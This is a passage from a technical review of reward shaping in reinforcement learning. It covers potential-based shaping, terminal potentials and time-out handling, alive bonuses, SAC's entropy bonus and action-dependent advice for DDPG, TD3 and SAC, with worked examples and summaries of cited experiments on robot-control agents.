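where d is the distance from the object to its target, λ is 0 or 1, and p is 1 or 2. With λ = 0, the agent receives a penalty for the remaining distance at every step. With λ = 1, it receives a reward for reducing the distance. DDPG failed on all three tasks with every version, both with and without HER. The best of these rewards was the penalty on squared distance, and it still did not solve any task. Rescaling the rewards, clipping large distances and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object didn't help.

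The version with λ = 1 is a potential difference without the discount factor, where the potential is −dᵖ. Here the missing γ was the only reason the reward defined a task at all. The training set-up treated episodes as though they never ended, and under that assumption the discounted sum of the rewards is

d(s₀)ᵖ − (1 − γ) × [d(s₁)ᵖ + γd(s₂)ᵖ + γ²d(s₃)ᵖ + …]

The part in square brackets is the total penalty from the version with λ = 0. The two versions therefore rank all policies in the same order, although they give the agent very different rewards at each step. With the correct discount, the sum would be d(s₀)ᵖ for every policy, so every policy would be optimal. The agent would therefore still need a task reward, which a potential-based term can guide it towards.

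Andrychowicz and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. One is that the distance reward doesn't match the test of success. In the pushing task, an attempt succeeded if the box ended within 7 cm of its target. Suppose one policy puts the box exactly on target half the time and leaves it 30 cm away otherwise, while another always leaves it 15 cm away. The average squared distance is 450 cm² for the first policy and 225 cm² for the second, so training on squared distance favors the second policy, even though it never succeeds.

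Their other explanation is that distance rewards penalise clumsy pushes, so some agents learned not to touch the box. This exploration failure can happen even if the best policy under the distance reward would solve the task.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The agent received only the distance reward. Adding the success reward would have given an additional advantage to a policy that put the box on target. The paper limits its conclusion to the simple, general-purpose rewards it tested, and notes that successful work on hard manipulation tasks usually relied on more complicated ones.

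A year later, the same group reported better results with dense rewards. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) trained DDPG with and without HER, using sparse or dense rewards, on four robot-arm tasks and four robotic-hand tasks. They ran each combination five times.

All four combinations solved the easiest arm task, moving the gripper to a target. On the other three, DDPG alone typically learned more easily from dense rewards than from sparse ones. DDPG with HER did best with sparse rewards, though it also learned from dense ones. On the hand tasks, DDPG alone often learned nothing, and HER worked much better with sparse rewards than with dense ones.

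Plappert and colleagues suggest two reasons why HER worked better with sparse rewards. A critic trained on sparse rewards only has to distinguish successful states from failed ones, while one trained on dense rewards has to fit a complicated function of distances and rotations. A dense reward also favors one way of doing the task. For example, it may be best to grasp an object firmly before turning it, but a reward for reducing the error encourages the hand to start turning at once.

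The comparison suggests that the value of a dense reward depends on what other feedback the agent has. Without HER, DDPG rarely succeeds, so a rough dense reward can help more than it hurts. With HER, the replay buffer already contains many successes, and the dense reward mostly makes the value function harder for the critic to learn. It is unclear why DDPG with HER could learn from dense rewards in 2018 but not in 2017. Several details of the tasks and the training changed between the two papers, and neither isolates the cause.

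### A changed optimum or a failure to find it

An agent that ignores the task may be following the best policy for R + F, or it may have failed to find that policy. The agent can behave the same way in both cases, but they need different remedies.

Suppose an agent in the two-state task starts with every estimate at 0, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and happens to return to A on its first visit to B. With a bonus of either 1 or 3, its estimate for returning is positive after this first lap. Its estimate for exiting is still 0, so it never tries the exit and circles forever.

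If the bonus is 1, circling is worth 4.7 and the exit is worth 10, so more exploration solves the problem. Once the agent has tried the exit and learned its value, it will keep exiting. If the bonus is 3, circling is worth 14.2. The designer then has to change the reward, because an agent that explores more will only learn that circling is better.

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied agents that get stuck even though the best outcome is unchanged. The reward depends only on where an episode ends. The agent receives 1 if it finishes close enough to the goal, and otherwise a penalty equal to the remaining distance. Reaching the goal therefore gives the highest possible reward, as in the original task, but the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the agent can reach the goal reliably. If it can't, a policy that always ends fairly near the goal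 may earn more reward on average than one that sometimes succeeds and otherwise ends far away, as in the example with the box.

One experiment used PPO to train an agent to move through a maze. A corridor led to a spot close to the goal in straight-line distance, but a wall stood in between. In all five runs, the agent learned to go down this corridor and never reached the goal. Reaching it required moving away from the goal first, and small changes to the agent's policy only lowered the reward. The same thing happened to a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze.

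Trott and colleagues' remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs episodes in pairs with the same start and goal. Each episode's reward is lower if it ends near where the other ended, which pushes the agent away from dead ends. With this change, PPO reached the goal in all five runs in the first maze. DDPG with HER, which used only sparse rewards, reached it in one of five. Trott and colleagues didn't train DDPG on the distance reward, so their experiment is only indirect evidence of how that reward would affect DDPG.

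A distance reward can mislead an agent even when there is no wall to go around. In another of their tasks, the agent moves over a 13 by 13 grid and switches pixels on to copy a pattern. It can finish without ever increasing the number of wrong pixels. But an untrained agent switches pixels almost at random, which usually makes the picture worse, so PPO agents quickly learned to stop switching them. In a similar building task in Minecraft, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. The DDPG agent avoided touching the box for the same reason.

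Off-policy methods may escape this trap more easily, since they can make the agent take random actions and still learn from the results. DQN gradually learned the pixel task, although it needed a reward at every step instead of only at the end. DDPG and TD3 also add random noise to their actions, but small random movements of a robot arm are unlikely to produce the careful push that the agent needs to discover.

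Both problems may have affected the bicycle. Suppose again that the bonus equals the distance gained. A bicycle riding in a circle then earns on average about 0.32 per metre, while one riding straight towards the goal earns 1 per metre. An agent that rode most of the way to the goal and circled there would therefore have earned more than one that circled around its starting point. If the bonus worked roughly like this, it rewarded circling, and the agent also failed to find the best policy for that reward.

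Similar behavior appears in *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control* (2026), which compares PPO's method of limiting how far each update can change a policy with another called ASPO. With the same dense rewards and ten runs each, the final success rate was 81% with PPO's method and 28% with ASPO. The ASPO agents improved at first, but then their success rate fell while their return from the dense reward stayed fairly high. Recordings showed the robot grasping the object and hovering without completing the lift.

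The agents with PPO's method usually completed the lift, so the dense reward didn't make hovering inevitable. Comparing the returns of hovering and lifting under R + F would show which policy is better for that reward. If hovering has the lower return, the agent has failed to find the optimum, but if it has the higher return, the reward needs to change. Both methods are on-policy, so the size of the gap between them is weak evidence about TD3 or SAC.

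### One reward, different algorithms

Two algorithms can learn noticeably different behavior from the same reward. Seo and colleagues trained a simulated G1 humanoid robot to walk, using a reward that others had tuned for PPO. PPO learned a natural gait from it, but FastTD3 learned to walk with abrupt arm movements that made the policy unsuitable for a real robot.

With stronger penalties in the reward, FastTD3 learned a smooth gait. PPO trained slowly on the same reward, and the robot walked too slowly to be useful.

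A likely reason PPO and FastTD3 learned different gaits from the same reward is that many gaits have almost the same return. A change in the set of optimal policies can't by itself explain the difference, because that set doesn't depend on the algorithm. If a penalty on jerky movements is small, a robot that swings its arms loses little return, and details of the algorithm can determine which gait it learns. A stronger penalty widens the gap in return between gaits but can also make the robot too cautious, which seems to have happened with PPO. The evidence is a visual comparison of gaits on one robot, so it shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

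Seo and colleagues conclude that the return may not capture how useful a policy is in practice. The example also shows that it isn't always clear which terms belong to the task. The penalty on jerky movements is an ad hoc shaping term if the task is only to walk at the commanded speed, but it is part of the task if the robot must also move smoothly enough to run on real hardware. A designer has to settle this before asking whether a term has changed the optimal policy.

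In their later work on humanoids, Seo and colleagues used a much simpler reward, with fewer than 10 terms, while rewards for humanoid walking often have more than 20. The main terms reward the robot for matching the commanded speed and turning rate. Others guide the height of its feet and penalise extreme joint positions, crossed feet, a tilted body and abrupt changes of action. The robot also earns a reward for each time step it stays upright, and the effect of this reward depends on how episodes end.

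This reward produced robust walking with FastSAC (a fast version of SAC), FastTD3 and PPO, and on two robots, which suggests that algorithms don't always need separate rewards. But the new training method also changed the networks, the critics and many settings, and Seo and colleagues did not test the simpler reward separately. They also plotted the reward for matching the commanded forward speed instead of the total reward, which leaves the penalties out of the comparison.

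Seo and colleagues say that gradually raising the penalty weights makes exploration considerably easier. An agent that is penalized heavily for every clumsy movement early in training may learn to stand still, much as DDPG learned not to touch the box.

*AtomicRL* (2026), a method for long manipulation tasks, by contrast reduces the weight of its guiding rewards during training. In its experiments, a reward for each completed subtask led to more success than a denser reward for progress at every moment, at least with the method's own training algorithm. Dense rewards helped while the robot rarely succeeded, but later they seemed to make it favour small local gains over the final success reward. The two schedules are consistent, since penalties do the most harm before the agent has learned the task and guidance is least useful afterwards.

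## Why do episode endings and per-step rewards matter?

When a task can end, potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies only if the potential is 0 in every state where the task ends. Otherwise, the shaping terms leave a remainder in the return that depends on how the episode ends. A constant reward per step doesn't change the optimal policies in an endless task, but when episodes can end, it favors longer episodes if it is positive and shorter ones if it is negative. SAC's entropy bonus acts as such a reward.

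### What remains when an episode ends

In an endless task, the last potential in the telescoping sum shrinks to nothing. If an episode ends after T steps, the shaping terms add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence the starting state s₀, but its actions determine both T and the final state s_T.

Suppose the two-state task has a second exit from B, called H, which gives a reward of 8 instead of 10. If the potential is 3 at H and 0 everywhere else, leaving through H is worth 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 10.7 and leaving through G is still worth 10, so the agent learns to leave through H, the worse exit.

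Grześ (2017) derived this remainder in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* and gave a similar example. One goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first goal becomes the better choice for any discount factor above about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode terminates. In the two-state task, both exits then earn the same shaping term, −Φ(B), and G is again better by 2.

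Two similar rules don't solve the problem, as Grześ explained in a talk on the paper. Ng and colleagues required the shaping reward F to be 0 for moves that start in a goal state, but the agent never makes such moves, so the rule does not constrain the goal's potential. In his doctoral thesis, Grześ had proposed setting F to 0 on the final step, but then the potential of the second-to-last state never cancels. For example, with a potential of −11 at B and F = 0 on the final step, exiting at G is worth 10, but circling forever is worth 11.

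Giving every exit the same nonzero potential is safe only if there is no discounting and every policy eventually reaches an exit. With discounting, the remainder γᵀΦ(s_T) still depends on when the episode ends. If G is the only exit and has a potential of −12, exiting yields a return of 10 − 10.8 = −0.8, so the agent does better by circling forever, which yields 0.

*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes the same remainder as a bias that comes from training with a finite horizon. A wrong terminal potential can change the final decisions of even a very long episode, because the critic also compares actions in the last state before the end. With γ = 0.99, the terminal potential is multiplied by γᵀ, or about 0.00004, at the start of a 1,000-step episode, but by 0.99 in that last state.

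When the potential is a network trained to recognise progress, it will usually give the goal its highest output. Bahrpeyma notes that nothing in the learning process makes this output 0, so the program has to override it. Müller and Kudenko's method, which is based on a vision language model, does this by using the network's output only for states that don't end the task.

A terminal potential of 0 can still make endings look good or bad early in training. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a robot that falls over 5 metres away receives a shaping term of +5 on its last step. The optimal policy doesn't change, because a robot that walks to the goal from there collects the same discounted total of shaping terms. But an untrained critic may learn the immediate +5 long before it learns the value of walking. With initial Q-values of 0 and a reward of 1 only at the goal, Müller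 and Kudenko recommend potentials between 0 and 1, so that the last step earns a positive reward at the goal and a negative one anywhere else.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) argues against Grześ's rule because a terminal potential of 0 gives all episodes that miss the goal the same return, however close the agent came. The method therefore keeps nonzero terminal potentials, giving up guaranteed invariance for a stronger push towards the goal. This may suit a designer who cares most about learning speed. But a critic that updates after every step can still learn from the individual shaping terms, even if their total is the same for every failed episode.

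### One flag for the critic and the potential

The next state s′ enters the critic's target twice, through γΦ(s′) in the shaping term and through the critic's estimate for s′. With shaping, an accurate estimate equals the unshaped value minus Φ(s′), so the two potentials cancel. They cancel only if the program keeps both terms or drops both. The safest approach is to use the same flag in each:

F = γ(1 − d)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

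y = R + F + γ(1 − d) × (estimated value of s′)

Here d is the termination flag, which stays 0 after truncation. The estimated value is the one the algorithm normally uses, including the entropy term in SAC.

| Event | Estimated value of s′ | Shaping term F |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | keep | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Termination | drop | −Φ(s) |
| Truncation | keep | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |

Grześ, and Müller and Kudenko, also ask for a potential of 0 where a time limit cuts an episode off. This is right if the learner counts no reward after the cut-off, but wrong if the critic still estimates future value beyond it, because that estimate still contains −Φ(s′).

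The two-state task shows the size of the error. Suppose a time limit stops an episode just after the agent moves from A to B. The potential is 5 at B and 0 elsewhere, so the shaped value of B is 10 − 5 = 5.

| Estimated value of B | γΦ(B) in F | Target for moving from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 |
| kept | dropped | 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 |
| dropped | kept | 4.5 + 0 = 4.5 |
| dropped | dropped | 0 |

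The correct target is 9. The second row can occur when the learning algorithm handles time limits correctly but the reward wrapper sets F to −Φ(s) at every ending. The third row can occur when the wrapper is correct but the algorithm records time-outs as terminations. In the last row, the target is wrong by 9, but it would also be 0 without shaping. The program trains on a slightly different task, and the potential doesn't change that task further.

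The mixed cases can change the policy. Suppose the potential at B is −20, and the program keeps the estimated value but drops γΦ(B) at time-outs. The target for a move from A to B is then 27 instead of 9 whenever the move ends in a time-out. The critic averages over the transitions in the replay buffer, so once about 12% of the stored moves from A to B are time-outs, its estimate is higher for returning from B to A than for exiting. The agent then circles because the program mishandles time-outs, even though the potential is valid.

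The same rule also applies to tasks that end gradually. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the discount factor by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the agent violates safety constraints. If a potential were added to such a method, F would need to use the same reduced discount factor.

### Storing the right last state

Many simulators reset automatically when an episode ends, so the observation they return may be the first state of the next episode instead of the last state of the old one. A program that uses this observation as s′ will compute both Φ(s′) and the estimated value from the wrong state.

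*Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on training legged robots with SAC, stores the true last observation for this purpose. An on-policy method can calculate that state's value while collecting data, because it uses the data immediately. SAC may sample the same transition from its replay buffer much later, after the critic and actor have changed, so a value calculated during collection would be out of date. The paper's method therefore recalculates the value each time it samples the transition. *MINT* (2026), which extends SAC and TD3 to multi-step targets, also keeps the estimated value when a recording stops only because of a time limit.

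### What happens if time-outs count as terminations?

If the state doesn't show how much time is left, counting time-outs as terminations pulls the critic's estimates towards 0, more strongly for shorter time limits. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step forever and γ = 0.99, so the correct value is 100. If a time limit of 1,000 steps counts as a termination, each step appears to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the task, and the value falls to about 91. With a limit of 200 steps, it falls to about 67. The mistake works like a lower discount factor, so it favors rewards that come sooner. This happens in DDPG, TD3 and SAC because all three leave the next state's estimated value out of the target when d = 1.

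Pardo and colleagues tested the correct treatment of time-outs with PPO. They trained Hopper agents in episodes of only 200 steps but kept the estimated value at each time-out. The trained agents could hop for at least a million steps.

Pardo and colleagues' experiment with a replay buffer is more relevant to off-policy methods. As an agent improves, it times out in different places and less often, so old time-outs in the buffer no longer match its behavior. They trained tabular Q-learning on a grid with a 200-step limit, averaging 30 runs per setting. When time-outs counted as terminations, larger buffers made learning much worse. When the learner kept the estimated value at time-outs, it learned faster and the buffer size made almost no difference. They did not test DDPG, TD3 or SAC, but all three use a replay buffer and the same kind of target.

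Some tasks end at a fixed time, such as a contest to travel as far as possible in 300 steps. In these tasks a time-out is a termination, so the terminal potential must be 0. Pardo and colleagues argue that the agent's input should also include the remaining time, since the best action may depend on it. With this input, their Hopper agents learned to throw themselves forward just before the end.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert could press a robot's emergency stop, and the agent received a penalty for each stop. In one test, the researchers removed the penalty but still recorded each stop as a termination. Because a stop then meant losing all future reward, the agent learned to avoid stops above all else, and its success rate collapsed. The paper's method records stops as truncations, so the critic's target is −e + γV(s′) instead of −e, where e is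 the penalty.

### Alive bonuses and time penalties

An alive bonus is a constant reward for every step before the episode ends. A time penalty is the same thing with a negative sign. In an endless task, a constant c per step is a potential-based term with

Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ)

This is the constant shift that Müller and Kudenko applied to their potentials, and it can't change which policy is best.

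When a task can end, the reward shift adds c/(1 − γ) on the last step instead of c, which makes up for the constant rewards the agent misses by finishing. An ordinary alive bonus leaves this out, so the agent loses future bonuses when it finishes.

In the two-state task, suppose the agent receives a reward of c on every step, including the one that exits. Exiting from B is worth 10 + c, and circling forever is worth c/(1 − 0.9) = 10c. Circling is better when c exceeds 10/9, or about 1.11.

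| Constant per step | Exit at once | One lap, then exit | Circle forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9 | 5.4 | −10 |
| 0 | 10 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 10.8 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12 |

The threshold is 10(1 − γ)/γ for any discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99 it is about 0.10, so an alive bonus of 0.1 per step can nearly cancel a final reward of 10. An agent can earn the full alive bonus by standing still, unlike the progress bonus in the last section, which requires it to move.

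Pardo and colleagues saw this in Hopper, where the standard reward includes a bonus for staying alive. Without discounting or information about the remaining time, PPO agents learned to stay in place and collect at least that bonus. Training was also unstable in this setting, so the bonus was probably not the only cause.

A time penalty causes the opposite problem when there is an easy way to fail. Suppose a robot is 50 steps from a goal worth 1, γ = 0.99, and falling over ends the episode with no other cost. A penalty above about 0.016 per step makes falling over immediately better than walking to the goal. If reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode, a time penalty can't cause this problem and favors shorter routes.

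A designer who wants a constant reward without these effects can give the agent, on termination, the rewards it misses by ending the episode. In the two-state task, the return from exiting is then 10 + c/(1 − 0.9) = 10 + 10c, which is always 10 more than the return from circling. However, as in Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments, a large final reward can mislead exploration, because the agent receives it for failing as well as for succeeding.

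### Survival bias in TD3

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found this problem in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a task reward. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's. Its output, D, is near 1 for actions that look like the expert's and near 0 for others. Kostrikov and colleagues trained the agent with TD3, using a reward based on D.

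The formula for this reward determines its sign:

- **−log(1 − D)** is always positive, so it acts as an alive bonus.
- **log D** is always negative, so it acts as a time penalty.
- **log D − log(1 − D)** can have either sign. It tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily recognise the agent's actions.

All three formulas give higher rewards to actions that look more like the expert's. They differ in whether the agent gains or loses by ending the episode, because earlier methods implicitly gave a reward of 0 after the end.

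Kostrikov and colleagues illustrated the positive reward with a task much like the two-state task. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent that detours back to the first state earns the reward for the expert's first move twice. With γ = 0.99, the detour gives a lower return than the expert's path only if the reward for the first move is below about 2% of the reward for the last. They calculated that with an ideal discriminator it is about 63%, so the detour gives a higher return even though the expert never takes it.

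In one test, an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5 gave the agent the same positive reward at every step, so the reward contained no information about the expert. On Hopper, where falling ends the episode, the agent still reached a return of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and outperformed an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward captures what the expert was doing.

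The same positive reward failed in two simulated tasks where speed mattered. A robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible in the first task and push one block next to another in the second. The agent didn't learn either task, even with 600 human demonstrations.

The remedy was to learn a reward for what happens after the end. Kostrikov and colleagues added an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode terminates and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state, and the critic learns its value like that of any other. The final transition is then worth

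r(s_T, a_T) + γr_abs/(1 − γ)

where r_abs is the reward per step in the absorbing state. If the expert also finishes early, the absorbing state earns a high reward and finishing no longer has a cost. With this change, the agent quickly learned both tasks with the robot arm. Calculating the sum directly from the formula was much less stable than letting the critic learn it.

In these experiments, the learned reward replaced the task reward, whereas a shaping term is added to the task reward. A large enough task reward can outweigh a survival bias, as the reward for exiting does in the two-state task when c is below 1.11. The experiments still show that the bias occurs in TD3 and can determine whether an agent learns a task.

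### SAC's entropy bonus as a per-step reward

SAC adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward at each future step until the episode terminates. This bonus is not potential-based, because it depends on how random the policy is and no correction at termination offsets the bonuses the agent loses by finishing.

With continuous actions, entropy can be negative. An action spread evenly between −1 and 1 has an entropy of about 0.69, but one confined to an interval narrower than 1 has an entropy below 0. SAC's automatic temperature adjustment usually aims for an average entropy of minus the number of action dimensions, as Zhan and colleagues note. For a robot with six action dimensions, the target is −6. If α is 0.2, the entropy term averages

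0.2 × (−6) = −1.2 per step

The entropy term of about −1.2 per step acts as a time penalty. With γ = 0.99, it lowers the return from continuing forever by about 119 compared with ending the episode at once. An alive bonus of 1 per step would not offset it, because the two would still add up to −0.2 per step.

Early in training, the entropy term is often positive instead. An untrained policy that samples each of six action dimensions uniformly between −1 and 1 has an entropy of about 4.2. With an initial α of 1, the agent receives about +4.2 per step, which favors long episodes. As the policy narrows, the term can become negative, changing from an alive bonus to a time penalty.

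*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) provides the best direct evidence by comparing SAC with two variants. SACLite removes entropy from the critic's target but keeps it in the actor's update. SACZero keeps entropy in both places but subtracts its running average from the critic's reward, so the bonus averages about 0.

The first task was a chain of five positions. The agent lost 0.05 per step and could end the episode only by reaching the right-hand end. With α fixed at 0.2, a random policy received an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so it gained a net 0.09 for each step it stayed in the chain. SAC made almost no progress over nine runs, while both variants learned to reach the end. When SAC could adjust α, it eventually succeeded every time, but it needed more training than the variants.

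Yu and colleagues then removed the episode ending, so that the agent could stay at the right-hand end indefinitely. All three methods now performed equally well. The theory of constant rewards predicts this result, which makes the episode ending the most likely cause of the earlier difference.

In a more realistic task, a two-legged robot had to walk across rough ground. Falling ended the episode with a penalty of 100. After about a million steps, SAC learned to do the splits and stay on the ground without moving forward, which let it collect the entropy bonus until the time limit. The bonus had largely disappeared by about 1.2 million steps, but one agent was still doing the splits at 2 million. SACLite and SACZero abandoned such behavior quickly. A temporary per-step reward can therefore affect the learned policy even after it stops changing which policy is best.

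SAC and SACLite performed about equally well on Hopper, Ant, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, so the effect is not universal. Episode endings also can't explain every difference between the two, because SAC did much worse than SACLite on two robot-arm tasks that never end. The moving critic targets discussed earlier are another possible cause.

Yu and colleagues' clearest examples all involve a positive bonus. They note that negative entropy should lead agents to end episodes too early, but did not isolate that case. Results from Zhan and colleagues give only a rough indication of whether this happens. On Humanoid, where falling ends the episode, SAC reached an average return of about 9,300 and TD3 about 5,600. On Hopper, SAC reached about 2,500 and TD3 about 3,600. SAC's Humanoid result would be surprising if negative entropy strongly favored falling, but the two algorithms differ in too many ways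 for this comparison to measure the effect.

In the two-state task with α = 1, removing entropy from the critic's target, as SACLite does, raises the probability of exiting from about 85% to 89%. The remaining randomness comes from the actor's update, which still includes entropy. When a designer adds a constant alive bonus or time penalty to SAC, its effect depends on the sum of that constant and the entropy term. Logging α times the entropy during training shows whether this sum is positive or negative, and whether its sign changes.

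## Can action advice or an arbitrary bonus be added safely?

Action advice is safe if the actor adds it back to the critic's estimate before comparing actions. An arbitrary bonus is harder to make safe. The designer can subtract each bonus later, fade the bonus out, or cancel only the part that would make a worse action look better. In theory, all three methods preserve the optimal policy, but subtracting and fading did worse than the unmodified bonus in the one hard exploration problem where researchers compared them.

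### Potentials that depend on the action

Some knowledge is about actions, not states. A person who demonstrates a task, for example, shows what to do in each position. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action as well:

F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

Here a′ is the next action. If the task ends at s′, there is no next action and the first term is 0.

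Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a fixed policy. The discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁,a₁) − Φ(s,a)] + γ[γΦ(s₂,a₂) − Φ(s₁,a₁)] + … = −Φ(s,a)

because the later potentials cancel, as they do when the potential depends only on the state. The values under R + F are therefore

Q_{R+F}(s,a) = Q_R(s,a) − Φ(s,a)

With action advice, shaping subtracts each action's own potential, Φ(s, a), from its Q-value, which can change the ranking of actions. To recover the ranking under R, the actor has to maximize Q_{R+F} + Φ.

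Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9 under R, and a designer gives the better one a potential of 3.

| Action | Value under R | Advice Φ | Value under R + F | With Φ added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 10 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Worse | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

An actor that maximizes only the critic's estimate picks the worse action, because that action's estimate is 9 and the better action's is 7. The immediate shaping reward can also penalize the recommended action. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) give an example in which a single recommended action has a potential of 1 and all others have 0. Without discounting, taking the recommended action gives a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1.

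In the two-state task, an uncorrected actor may never settle on an action. Suppose exiting from B has a potential of 3. While the actor exits, the critic's values are 7 for exiting and 8.1 for returning to A, so the actor switches to returning. Once it always returns, returning is worth 0 and exiting is still worth 7, so it switches back.

With continuous actions, the error can reverse the actor's direction. Let the true value be Q = −(a − 1)², so that a = 1 is best, and let the advice be Φ = −2(a − 1)², which correctly favors a = 1. The critic learns

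Q − Φ = (a − 1)²

This is lowest at the best action. At a = 0.5 its slope is −1, so a DDPG actor lowers its action, moving away from 1, until it reaches the limit of the action range. With Φ added back, the slope is +1 and the actor moves towards 1.

Weaker advice can also do harm if it is wrong. With Φ = −0.5(a − 2)², which recommends a = 2, the uncorrected actor settles at a = 0, while the corrected actor still settles at a = 1.

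### The corrected objectives

If Q, Q₁ and Q₂ are critics trained on R + F, the corrected actor objectives are:

- **DDPG:** maximize Q(s, μ(s)) + Φ(s, μ(s))
- **TD3:** maximize Q₁(s, μ(s)) + Φ(s, μ(s))
- **SAC:** minimize the average of α log π(a|s) − min(Q₁(s,a), Q₂(s,a)) − Φ(s,a)

These actors normally learn from slopes with respect to the action, so Φ needs a useful slope too. Yes-or-no advice doesn't have one.

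The critic's target also needs care. The action a′ in F must be the same one that the target uses to estimate the next value: μ′(s′) in DDPG, the noisy action ã in TD3 and the sampled action in SAC. Otherwise the potentials don't cancel. A reward wrapper would use the action the agent actually took next, which often came from an older actor with exploration noise. The target would then be wrong by

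γ[Φ(s′, action taken) − Φ(s′, a′)]

The program should therefore store R and compute F when it samples a batch.

With both corrections, Φ acts as a fixed offset to the critic's output, just as a state potential does. A new network's outputs are usually near 0, so at first the actor mostly follows the advice. As the critic learns the task's values, it cancels any errors in the advice.

Xiao and colleagues tested potential-based advice with an advantage actor-critic, which resembles PPO more than SAC. Their test on a continuous version of Mountain Car is the closest evidence on how this advice would work with SAC.

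### TD3 with advice from demonstrations

In *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020) trained TD3 with action-dependent potentials. They learned each potential before training began, using only the states and actions recorded in demonstrations.

One version used a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how probable each state-action pair is among the demonstrations. Its potential was a multiple of the log of that probability. The other used a generative adversarial network, in which a discriminator learns to score real demonstrations above generated ones. Its potential was a multiple of the discriminator's score.

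Wu and colleagues' actor update maximizes Q₁ + Φ, so it includes the correction. Their replay buffer stores only the task reward, and their code computes F with the same noisy next action used in TD3's target.

The first tests of the method used two simulated tasks, inserting a peg into a hole and moving an object to a target. The reward was −1 at every step until the robot succeeded and 0 while it stayed successful. TD3 alone never found the goal. An agent trained only to copy the demonstrations succeeded from some starting positions. Both kinds of shaping led to successful policies, although one of the five runs with the adversarial network failed.

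To test bad advice, Wu and colleagues used a two-dimensional version of peg insertion. Some demonstrations lifted the peg too high, and others pushed it away from the best route at places the robot had to pass through. Both shaped agents still found the optimal policy. They also tested TD3 with a penalty for departing from the demonstrations, a common way to combine reinforcement learning with demonstrations. That agent's result depended on the penalty's weight, and it learned a worse policy when the weight was too high.

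On a real Franka robot arm, TD3 with the adversarial potential learned to insert the peg in about 200 episodes, while TD3 alone didn't find the hole. Performance later fell because, according to Wu and colleagues, the agent tried to shorten its route, which made the peg hit the holder more often.

These results show that corrected advice can work in TD3, but not how much the correction contributed, since the experiments had no uncorrected version. The actor also trained on states from the demonstrations, which may have helped by itself. Wu and colleagues note that if the potential has sharp peaks around the demonstrations, the actor can get stuck on one. The correction puts the potential's slope directly into the actor's update, so the designer has to keep the potential smooth.

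### Converting any bonus into a potential

A designer may find it easier to write "reward moving right" than to invent a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any bonus b(s,a) automatically. The program learns a second value function, Φ, from the negative of the bonus:

Φ(s,a) = −b(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′,a′)]

Rearranging this gives

γE[Φ(s′,a′)] − Φ(s,a) = b(s,a)

The left side is the average shaping term, so the agent receives the intended bonus on average, but in potential-based form. The potential changes during training because the program is learning it. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the shaping terms add up to −Φ₀(s,a), where Φ₀ is the potential at the start of training, so the actor would need no correction if Φ₀ is 0 everywhere.

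*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified the error. The starting potential is the right correction only for the first action. For an action taken at time t, the discounted shaping rewards from then on sum to −Φₜ(s,a), the negative of the potential at that time.

The consequence is clearest once Φ has converged. It is then the negative of the expected discounted sum of future bonuses, which can be written as −Q_b. Therefore

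Q_{R+F} = Q_R − Φ = Q_R + Q_b

The critic would learn exactly this if the designer had added the bonus directly. In the two-state task with a bonus of 3 for arriving at B, suppose the agent plans to exit on its next visit. The potential of returning to A is −0.9 × 3 = −2.7, so returning is worth 8.1 + 2.7 = 10.8, more than the 10 for exiting. Adding the bonus directly also gives 10.8.

Harutyunyan and colleagues' experiments had looked promising. In one, a Sarsa agent on a 20 by 20 grid received a bonus for moving right or down towards the goal. When the bonus was added directly, the agent got worse over time because it found a loop that earned the bonus repeatedly. With the converted bonus, it learned faster than without shaping. The equality above holds only after Φ has converged, which may be why the converted bonus didn't trap the agent within 100 episodes. The conversion also gave the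 best results on a pole-balancing task.

Both experiments used helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues tried harmful advice that rewarded moves away from the goal on a 2 by 2 grid. Sarsa with the converted bonus did not reach the optimal policy, even with more exploration, but it did when they added Φₜ back.

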